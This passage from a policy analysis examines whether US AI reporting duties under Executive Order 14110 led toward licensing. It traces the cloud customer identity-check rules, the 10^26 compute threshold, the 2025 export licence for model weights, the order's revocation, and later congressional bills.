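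The advice counts against the prediction that reporting would lead to licensing, at least for 2024. Biden had invited his officials to propose limits on release, and they recommended none, although they already had the survey and were preparing a reporting rule. The critics could reply that NTIA had made future restrictions depend on evidence, and that quarterly reports to another office in the same department would supply some of it.

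The two policies would have worked badly together in an emergency, however. If Larkfield had published its weights on 20 June instead of selling access, BIS would have received the test results on 21 August, when thousands of people might already have had copies. Withdrawing a licence then would not have helped. To prevent the release, the government would have needed the results before 20 June and a law that let it refuse permission.

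## Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

A developer anywhere in the world that lacks enough chips can rent them from a cloud company. In sections 4.2(c) and (d) of Executive Order 14110, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. The rules would also make foreign resellers of American cloud services check who their own customers were. The department only had to propose these rules, but it had to impose the reporting duties on American developers within 90 days.

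The scheme also came with a power that the developers' reports lacked, because the Commerce Secretary could have closed some customers' accounts.

### An older order and a different law

Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers before Biden did. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, he signed Executive Order 13984 (*Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*). Hackers abroad were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records, so Trump wanted cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign account holder. His national security adviser said in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) that the order closed "a longstanding, critical, security loophole". The order did not mention AI.

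The Commerce Department had 180 days to propose a rule and missed the deadline by two and a half years. It requested public comments in September 2021 and received 21. On 29 January 2024 it published BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a single proposal to carry out both presidents' orders.

Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. Once a president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets him regulate or forbid transactions in which foreigners have an interest. They used the emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious hacking. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), dated the day he signed his order, Biden told Congress that he was taking further steps under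 that emergency.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis for the developers' reports, lets officials question any company but does not let them forbid anything. The proposed rule rested on IEEPA, which lets them forbid a great deal as long as a foreigner is involved. A willful violation of the rule could also have brought a fine of $1 million or 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year under Section 705.

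### Checking the customer

The proposal covered companies that rent out processing power, storage or networks that customers use to run their own software. It also covered free trials and American resellers, but not the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies.

Each company would have needed a written programme for identifying its customers. To find out which were foreign, it would first have had to ask every customer for a name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and record the internet addresses they used. If the customer was an organization, the company would also have had to identify any individual who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent of it. If the customer and all these individuals were American, the company would have had nothing more to do.

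Otherwise, the provider had to verify the foreigners' identities, through documents or other means, until it could reasonably believe it knew who they were. Its programme had to explain when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify someone's identity. It had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks. An American company that knew a reseller had not fixed its failures would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

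Every year, the company would have certified to BIS that it had reviewed its programme, updated it for new threats and counted the customers it could not verify. BIS could have inspected the programme, told the company to fix it and requested an audit. A new cloud company would have had to file its first certification before opening an account for any foreigner. This is close to registration, because the company would not have had to wait for an answer.

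BIS also asked the public whether it should "receive and approve all" of these programmes. That would have required cloud companies to get government approval for their procedures, but not for each customer. This idea is the clearest hint of licensing in the identity checks, but the draft only raised it as a question.

### Reporting a training run

Suppose Larkfield were a Canadian company that signed a contract on 10 January to rent American machines for its run on 1 March. The cloud company would have had until 25 January to report the run to BIS. It would have had to state who Larkfield and its owners were, how they were paying, roughly how many operations the run would take, when it would start and finish, and which chips it would use. It would also have had to describe the protections for the model weights and any theft of weights or similar breach in the previous four years. BIS could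 then have asked for more information, and the cloud company would have had 15 days to answer.

Larkfield could still have started on 1 March, because the cloud company did not have to wait for a reply. This was a reporting duty, but it was stricter on timing than the quarterly reports BIS later proposed for American developers, which could have arrived after a run had begun.

The cloud company could not have avoided the duty by ignoring the facts, because BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that a fact is true. The proposal gave several examples of reportable deals. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a large model. In another, a training run starts below the threshold and the trainer later realizes that the model will exceed it.

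Until the Secretary set other conditions, the order required reports on foreign customers only for models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. American developers had to report either a large model or a large cluster. A foreign developer could therefore have avoided the report by renting a slower cluster for longer.

BIS did not propose its own numerical threshold and planned to publish the technical conditions later in interpretive rules, which an agency can normally issue without inviting comments. Its definition covered models with "technical parameters of concern" that could help with activities such as tricking people into revealing passwords or spreading disinformation. Many ordinary chatbots can help with both, so BIS could have widened this duty considerably with little warning.

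### The power to close accounts

Trump's 2021 order also let the Secretary impose "special measures," which the 2024 proposal would have put into effect. The Secretary could prohibit or set conditions on accounts held by a foreign person who had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious hacking or supplying them to hackers. She could do the same to accounts held by anyone in a foreign country if a significant number of people there were using or supplying the services in this way.

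Before the Commerce Secretary could impose a measure, BIS would have had to investigate and consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would have had to weigh the harm to American cloud companies and to legitimate business, and publish her reasons. A measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless she renewed it.

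This was the only part of the scheme designed to let an official deny someone computing power. A cloud company might also have refused a customer it could not identify, but that would have been the company's decision. If BIS thought a cloud company's services might help a foreigner train a dangerous model, it could also have opened a separate review of the company's transactions under a 2019 Trump order. That review could have ended in a prohibition.

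Even so, the special measures were not licensing in the ordinary sense, because anyone could have opened an account until the Secretary named them or their country. She could have done so only in response to hacking, so she could not have acted against a foreign laboratory merely for training a very large model.

The power to set conditions could have come closer to licensing. If the Secretary had found that a country harboured many hackers, she could perhaps have required customers there to get BIS's approval before renting American machines. That would have been a licence for computing power, but it would have applied to one country's customers rather than to AI developers in general.

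None of this applied to the American Larkfield. The proposal defined Americans as broadly as BIS's later rule for developers did. If a foreign investor living abroad owned 30 percent of Larkfield, the cloud company would have had to verify the investor, but Larkfield would have remained an American customer. BIS could not have reached domestic companies by changing the definition, because IEEPA covers transactions with a foreign interest. Chaudhry's later proposal that cloud companies check their American customers too would have needed a different legal basis.

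The power to refuse was therefore older than Biden's order and came from a law poorly suited to use against American developers. It gives little support to the prediction that the developers' reporting duties would lead to licensing.

### Objections and replies

In January 2021 a law firm's alert, *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), warned that Trump's order could expand the government's ability to monitor users of internet services. Commenters later asked whether the checks would comply with European and Californian privacy law. BIS answered that those laws either did not protect the information or made an exception for it. It also dropped national identification numbers, which Trump had wanted companies to collect, and proposed that companies limit access to the records. But a cloud company cannot tell which customers are foreign without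 questioning all of them, so Americans would have had to give personal details too.

Most commenters in 2021 also expected the checks to be expensive. BIS estimated that they would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be of much use. The lower figure assumed that only about 25 companies were affected. The higher one added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought that most of them did not resell cloud services. Each company would pay an average of about $11,000 a year at the low end and $93,000 at the high end. BIS also miscalculated its own costs. It multiplied 500 notifications by two officials, ten hours and $102.30 an hour and got $409,200 instead of $1,023,000.

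To reduce the burden, BIS proposed to let each company design checks suited to its size and risks. It would also have exempted companies with good systems for detecting abuse from the checks, but not from reporting training runs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* reported that BIS pointed out that other industries already had similar customer checks.

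Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to get around them. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, agreed with the goal but called the proposed measures ineffective. This objection is strong when applied to hackers, who can rent a cheap server with a stolen identity, but much weaker when applied to AI training. A company that wants tens of thousands of chips for weeks has to negotiate a contract worth many millions of dollars, and would struggle to hide its identity.

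Commenters warned, however, that the mere threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to cloud companies based abroad. BIS answered that the Secretary would consider competitive harm before acting. That would have protected American companies from a rash decision, but they could still have lost customers who feared one.

The training reports raised the same problem, because a developer who disliked being reported could have rented chips in another country and the government would have learned nothing. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks as an important step, but sensibly advised BIS to hold back the training reports until allies had matching rules.

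It is less clear how closely cloud companies would have had to watch their customers. They would have had to describe the tools they used to detect reportable training runs. At 10^26 operations, this would have required little surveillance, because the size of the contract would have revealed the run. If BIS had set a much lower threshold, companies would have had to monitor thousands of customers more closely, and the objection would have been serious.

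### What happened after January 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's order, the training reports lost their legal basis, but the identity checks kept theirs because they came from Trump's own 2021 order. BIS could have finished the identity-check half of the rule, but it does not seem to have done so. In February 2026, a tracker's entry for the BIS proposal showed no matching final rule, though this is weak evidence because the tracker had not yet loaded the proposal's text. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal.

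Trump's 2021 order barred the Secretary from using special measures, such as closing accounts, until 180 days after the identity rules became final. If no final rule was issued, the Secretary never gained that power.

The nearest equivalent in late 2026 is an export control. On 19 November BIS put into effect an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the agency takes comments. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from avoiding limits on chip exports by renting the chips remotely in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to such companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence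 (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 has about 990 × 16, or 15,840, units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A cluster needed 50,000 to 100,000 H100s to be reportable under Biden's order. With 760 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years.

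The new rule also requires suppliers to ask foreign data centres whether their customers come from restricted countries. If a data centre will not answer, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This check is narrower than the 2024 proposal, which covered foreigners of every nationality. The rule probably does not apply to a Chinese company that rents machines in Virginia, since delivering chips within the United States is not an export. Trump set out to close that gap in 2021.

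For the customers it covers, though, the 2026 rule is much stricter than Biden's. In 2024 BIS wanted a report on a foreign customer's training run. Now a supplier or data centre needs permission before it provides the computing power, even if nobody is training a model. The rule slightly supports the broad forecast, because it reaches companies that train models for Chinese customers. It barely supports the causal forecast, because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the rule under Trump, and BIS based it on its long-standing export powers rather than on anything that cloud companies or developers had reported.

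## The compute threshold and the January 2025 export licence for model weights

The critics who warned about the compute threshold expected officials to lower it from 10^26 operations until it covered ordinary developers, and then to require a licence above it. Officials never lowered it, but on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump revoked the order, BIS used the same figure in an export rule. The rule would have required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with more than that amount of compute.

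### Which models passed 10^26 operations

As far as outsiders can tell, no company had released a model above the threshold by 20 January 2025. The first in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that February, about 15 months after Biden signed the order. Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that probably used more than 10^25 operations. Its estimates in mid-2025 included these:

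| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence | Out before the revocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0.21 × 10^26 | Low precision | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 0.38 × 10^26 | High precision | Yes |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.38 × 10^26 | Low precision | Yes |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 0.50 × 10^26 | Low precision | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.64 × 10^26 | Low precision | No |
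| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | No |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | No |

Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above the threshold, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 could have used as little as half that much compute. Many of the other figures are uncertain too, because Epoch AI infers them from models' scores on standard tests. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models whose training compute it knew, and an error of that size would put Gemini 1.0 Ultra just over the threshold. Epoch AI gives no figure for some 2024 models, such as OpenAI's o1 and Sora, although it thinks they used more than 10^25 operations. The best estimate of the number of models above the threshold during the order's lifetime is therefore zero, but one or two are possible.

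The reporting duties also covered models still in training, however. xAI released a model in February, so it had probably finished most of the training by 20 January and was very likely developing a reportable model while the order was in force.

### What a lower threshold would have done

BIS kept the compute threshold in its September 2024 proposed rule and wrote that the department "expects to update the technical conditions" as technology advanced. It had not done so when the order ended.

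A modest cut to the threshold would not have reached ordinary developers. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that pose systemic risks. That threshold would have covered 33 known models from 12 developers by mid-2025. Seven of the developers were American: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. None was a university or a volunteer project. Officials would have had to cut the threshold about a thousandfold, to 10^23, to cover hundreds of models. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above that level.

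Andrew Ng's argument that cheaper computing would bring more developers under an unchanged threshold has held up better. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 and 103 to 306 above 10^25, so a tenfold cut in the threshold would roughly double the number of models covered.

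These are counts of models, so a company that trains several is counted more than once. The number of developers would grow more slowly. Still, Epoch AI concluded that anyone regulating by training compute would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. If officials had left the threshold unchanged, the reporting duty would have become much wider by 2030, as critics correctly pointed out in 2023.

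### How the export licence worked

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or give it to a foreign person. BIS has required licences for advanced AI chips going to China since October 2022, a year before the order. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, extended the requirement to every country, with exceptions for allies and small orders. Under ordinary licences, most other countries could each have received chips totalling 790 million units of total processing performance between 2025 and 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, close to the smallest cluster that had to be reported under the order.

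BIS also added a control on model weights, the first ever according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. A company would have worked out whether it needed a licence in five steps:

1. Count the operations used in training. BIS controlled the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's alert.
2. Check whether the weights were already public. BIS did not control published weights, however large the model.
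3. Compare the model with the best published one. If matching that published model would have taken more operations than the company had used, BIS did not control the company's weights either.
4. Decide whether there was an export. Sending a copy abroad counted, and so could giving a foreigner access in the United States. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories.
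5. Look at who would receive the weights and where. A recipient based in the United States or one of the 18 could use an exception, and everyone else needed a licence.

The 18 allies included Canada, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and much of western Europe, but not Poland, India or Israel. Under the exception, an eligible company could have kept weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS would have reviewed applications for recipients based outside the allied countries under a "presumption of denial", according to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

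Larkfield, the imaginary American developer, could therefore have trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and released it to American customers without asking BIS. It could have sold access over the internet abroad, since BIS put no new restrictions on that, and it could have published the weights for anyone to download. It could also have kept a copy in its own data centre in Ireland or Brazil. But to sell a copy to a bank in India, it would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused.

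The exception came with security conditions. The company would have had to store the weights on machines that no other organization used, in a facility that an outside assessor certified every year as meeting strict federal standards. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights out within six months, the company would have had to limit it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For weights that fill two terabytes, this means any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes per second. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet these conditions. Licences often carry similar conditions, but under the exception a company could have decided for itself whether it qualified.

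The third step meant that the trigger could rise without any action by BIS. If someone had published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, Larkfield's model, at 2 × 10^26, would no longer have been controlled. The minimum would have stayed at 10^26, and better open models could only have raised the trigger, whereas critics had expected the threshold to fall.

### Permission for training abroad

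BIS also set conditions on some training runs. Data centre operators could apply for a status that made it easier to receive large numbers of chips. Operators with this status needed BIS's authorization to train a model above the threshold outside the United States and the 18 allies, or to rent out machines for such a run to a company based outside those countries. For example, an operator would have needed permission to rent machines to an Indian company for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. This may have applied even to machines in Virginia, because the wording does not limit the condition to machines abroad.

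This is the best evidence in the rule for the licensing prediction. In January 2024 BIS had proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers' training runs, and a year later it wanted the power to refuse some of those runs. Besides operators with the special status, the rule would have restricted companies in allied countries that used its exception to get chips without a licence. They would have had to certify that, without BIS's authorization, they would not rent the chips to companies based outside the United States and the 18 allies for runs above the threshold. American developers could still have trained models for themselves in the United States or an allied country without asking BIS.

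BIS also claimed authority over models that foreigners trained in their own countries on American chips. If a Brazilian company had trained a large closed model at home on H100s, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Argentina. The threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore have seriously limited what developers outside the United States and its allies could do with their models.

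### How the rule ended

Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. According to the Government Accountability Office, the department called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". No company had to get a licence for model weights under the rule.

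However, the rule had not been formally rescinded. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun that process, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it was complete. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had asked in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule that Congress could review. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet ready for review, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule Congress could review. The Congressional Record (2026) printed the decision on 18 May, and eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the exception for weights was still in the code on 7 August.

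Trump removed the reporting duties by signing an order, although critics had worried that they would be hard to remove. The licensing rule, by contrast, had still not been repealed 15 months after his administration stopped enforcing it. A later administration might be able to enforce it again by withdrawing the instruction to stop enforcement, but any company it pursued would probably go to court.

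### Did the order's threshold become a licence trigger?

Critics can point to the reuse of the order's compute threshold. In October 2023, the order required companies to file a report at 10^26 operations. Less than 15 months later, the bureau that collected those reports required an export licence at the same threshold. The law firm Mayer Brown had told clients in September 2024 that the reports might lead to further AI licensing controls, and the bureau introduced such controls within four months.

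Besides the order's compute threshold, the licensing rule drew on two reports that Biden had commissioned in parts of the order outside the reporting duties, where he asked officials for recommendations on regulating models. BIS cited the Department of Homeland Security's April 2024 report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (section 4.4) to explain the dangers of advanced models, and the NTIA report (section 4.6) to explain why it would not restrict open models.

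However, the licence was an export control, a form of regulation that had existed for decades before anyone trained a large model. BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and cited neither the Defense Production Act nor Executive Order 14110 as authority for the changes, so the licence did not depend on the order. The government had also licensed exports of encryption software in the 1990s, so applying export law to something easily copied was not new. Developers still needed no licence to train or release models within the United States.

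The reporting duties seem to have had very little influence on the licence for model weights. BIS based its account of the dangers on government assessments and did not mention the January 2024 survey. It had never collected a quarterly report. It may have learned something useful from the survey, but the 10^26 figure was available to anyone in the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The chip licence was partly meant to produce reports, since BIS wanted "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips.

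The rule therefore only weakly supports the causal forecast. It supports the broad forecast somewhat more, because Biden's officials decided that companies should need permission to do certain things with large models. But the licence applied only to sending weights abroad and to some foreign training, and it never took effect in practice. The rule matters mainly as a precedent, because the government also used export controls on Anthropic in 2026.

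Two states later used the same threshold without requiring a licence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, but they do not need the state's approval to train or release a model. The reader of thezvi's blog who expected the order to give later lawmakers a ready vocabulary was right, though legislators used it in these two laws to require disclosure.

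### Criticisms of compute as a trigger

Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, the three critics of licensing from Princeton and Stanford, doubted in 2023 that any compute threshold could show how risky a particular model was. Later reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 gave more reason for doubt, because they get some of their ability from extra computing while they answer a question, which a count of training operations may leave out. Because of this extra computing, Epoch AI could not estimate o1's training compute from its test scores.

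Training runs may also have stopped growing as fast as the thresholds' designers assumed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the late-2024 headlines declaring the end of scaling and the later disappointment with GPT-4.5, but argues that the race to train larger models is not over. In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. That is barely more than Grok-3, although the computing power used to train leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers may have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their runs. But if they are getting better models without much larger runs, officials will learn less from a compute threshold about which models are dangerous.

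*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different complaint, that the exemptions in the export rule made the threshold "largely symbolic". A company would have needed a licence to sell one copy of its weights to a bank in India, but not to publish them for the whole world, including China. Few companies would give away a model that cost $200 million just to avoid applying for a licence. But the exemption still left a gap in the protection, because a developer who wanted to publish such a model could have done so however dangerous it was.

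The comparison with published models would also have been hard to apply. A company had to work out how many operations it would take to match the best open model on a set of widely used tests. Epoch AI's results in a similar calculation were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. BIS allowed companies to ask it to confirm that a model was exempt, and developers near the exemption limit would have had good reason to do so.

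The usual reply to these criticisms is that compute is only a first filter. It lets officials ignore nearly every developer in the country before anyone can test a model, then look at what the few remaining models can do. According to Perkins Coie, another law firm, BIS treated compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance.

The reply works well for a reporting duty, because a mistake does little harm. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer spends a few weeks on paperwork, and the red-team results then show officials that the model poses little risk. The reply works less well for a licence, where the same mistake can block a sale or a training run. Under the export rule, Larkfield could not have escaped the licence later by showing that its model was harmless. Until the threshold next rose, its only way out was a comparison of its model's test scores with those of open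 models, and a high score on such tests does not mean that a model can help someone build a weapon.

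## Revocation in January 2025 and what was left of the duties

At a campaign rally in late 2023, within weeks of Biden signing Executive Order 14110, Donald Trump promised to repeal it. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. By then BIS had sent out one survey and drafted one rule, and no developer had filed a quarterly report.

### The promise to repeal the order

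At the rally Trump also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024). The Republican Party (2024) repeated his promise to repeal the order in the platform it adopted on 8 July, which devoted two sentences to AI. The party called the order dangerous, accused Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and said it supported AI development rooted in free speech. The party did not mention reports, computing power or licences in the platform, and it gave Defense One no further explanation.

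The complaint about speech had little to do with the order, which did not deal with social media moderation and touched on online content mainly through watermarks and standards for AI-generated material. Defense One cited Politico's reporting that technology companies and Republicans were trying to stop Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Voters do not seem to have been demanding repeal. In an Ipsos poll in autumn 2023, more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's measures, such as tests to make sure AI systems are safe.

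Divyansh Kaushik, who had warned in 2023 that developers might try to stay below the thresholds, told Defense One that agencies would have to go through full rulemaking to undo any final rules. A person at a technology trade association expected repeal to change very little apart from the continuing reports, because many of the order's deadlines had already passed. Both were right about where the order was most vulnerable to repeal, since the reporting rule was not final and the reports were meant to continue indefinitely.

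Kaushik also argued for keeping the reports, saying that without them the government would lack the information it needed for "the next steps of designing good regulation or designing good legislation". Critics feared the reports for much the same reason. Kaushik expected the reports to lead to further regulation or legislation, but he did not say that the next step should be licensing.

### Executive Orders 14148 and 14179

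Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 28 January. Executive Order 14110 is the 59th of the 78 Biden orders and memoranda it lists. In the opening section, Trump complained about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but he gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

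Revoking an executive order ends its instructions to officials, but a final regulation issued under it normally stays in force until the agency repeals it. If BIS had finished its rule in 2024, Larkfield, the imaginary developer, would still have had to email BIS on 15 April 2025, at least on paper. Trump therefore told two of his advisers to review everything the government had done under the 78 orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

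Trump gave more specific instructions on 23 January in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). His advisers had to identify actions taken under Biden's AI order that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. If an agency could not finish the changes immediately, it had to grant every available exemption until then.

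The instruction about exemptions suggests that a final reporting rule would not have protected the duties for long. BIS would have needed months to repeal the rule properly, but it could have excused developers from reporting or declined to enforce it, as it did with the export rule in May.

Trump gave a slightly different account in December 2025, eleven months after the revocation. In his order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" pursuant to Executive Order 14179. He had actually revoked Biden's order three days before signing Executive Order 14179, which already described it as "revoked".

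Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, welcomed the revocation because he thought solving the problems in AI required faster innovation. The Washington Times (2025) reported the next day that he had written that "doomers & decels", meaning people who fear AI or want to slow it down, had worked hard to get the order. He did not mention licensing in that passage.

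### What became of the rule, the survey and the AI Safety Institute

BIS never finalized its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the draft, but a proposed rule isn't binding either way. A later administration that wanted the reports would probably have to ask for comments again, because the technology has changed so much since 2024.

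Shortly after the revocation, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) said that many of the rules Biden had called for remained in place until agencies rescinded them. That was true of some of the order's results, but not of the quarterly reporting requirement, which had never taken effect.

BIS had already received answers to its January 2024 survey from developers and operators of large computing clusters, according to Wilson Sonsini. Neither of Trump's orders specifically mentioned these answers, and the government does not seem to have said what it did with them. BIS probably still has them. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule protects them whether or not Biden's order is in force.

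The answers companies gave under the order would be of little use to a licensing official now, because they describe the models and plans of early 2024, when no known model had reached 10^26 operations. A critic could still reasonably worry that the government kept the information after the duty ended.

The power to collect such information also survived, because BIS conducts its surveys under authority that Obama delegated in 2012, and that delegation was not on Trump's list of revoked orders. As long as the act was in force, Trump's Commerce Secretary could have sent developers a new survey.

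Revocation did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests advanced models, because Biden's order had not established it. The Commerce Department had created it inside NIST within days of the order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

Before the revocation, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish the results. But they could give officials earlier warning than the quarterly reports. Under a voluntary agreement, the government's testers might have found the danger in Larkfield's model before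 its release, instead of reading about it two months later.

From 20 January 2025, no developer had a federal duty to report a training run, a computing cluster or a safety test simply because of its size. Larkfield could have started its run on 1 March 2025 and later released the model without telling the federal government. It would still have had to meet ordinary duties, such as following export rules, and keep any promises it had made in contracts. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the federal approach as largely voluntary, including the testing arrangements in an order Trump signed that June.

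States partly filled the gap with disclosure laws, including California's, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Biden's order was the most comprehensive federal action on AI for only fifteen months.

### Licensing and testing bills in Congress

Only Congress could have required much more than reporting, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes. Senators proposed two laws that would have done so, one a month before the revocation and one eight months after.

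Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 December 2024. The bill would have created an Interagency Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to guard against the use of AI in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in one of those four fields.

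Under the bill, the owners of large data centres would have had to report to the office and check their customers. Developers would have needed the office's approval before release. Four of the senators had explained the idea in a framework that April. Larkfield would have notified the government before training, and officials would then have decided how widely it could share the finished model. They could have let it publish the weights of a low-risk model but limited a more dangerous one to vetted customers.

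This was licensing, and it closely matched the path the critics feared. The senators combined the order's compute threshold, reports on models and clusters, customer checks and the Commerce Department's involvement, and added the power to refuse permission. If Congress had passed the bill, that would have been good evidence that the reporting duties had made licensing easier to design. But the bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after it went to committee. Romney retired from the Senate the same day.

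Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

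If Larkfield released its model and ignored the programme for 30 days, it would owe at least $30 million, or 15 percent of the cost of its training run, compared with at most $10,000 for refusing to report under the Defense Production Act. But the bill sets no score that a model must reach, so if Larkfield cooperated fully, it could release the model even if the department's tests went badly. The bill requires testing before release but not a licence, although the department could delay a release for a long time by repeatedly asking for more documents.

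The bill's longer-term plans come closer to licensing. The Energy Department would have about a year to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, and the senators wanted it to consider licensing as one option. They also asked it to consider nationalization if AI far beyond human ability seemed likely to arrive. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

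The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, favored looser federal rules for AI. That same month he had introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. It was his first proposal under a plan to strengthen American leadership in AI, according to the *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), a survey by the lobbying firm BGR Group. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider, so Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had evidently not become law.

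The two senators had proposed a licensing body in September 2023, before Biden signed the order, and they proposed somewhat less in their 2025 bill. This is modest evidence against the causal forecast, since the reports do not seem to have pushed them any closer to licensing. It gives a little support to the broad forecast, because some senators in both parties still wanted control over releases after the duties had ended.

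### What revocation shows about the predictions

The critics assumed that small government powers are hard to remove. Trump removed the reporting duties with one line in a list of revoked orders and faced almost no political consequences. This is strong evidence that a new duty resting only on an executive order can disappear quickly when the other party wins the presidency. By a count of the list, Trump revoked about two in five of Biden's executive orders that day (67 of 162).

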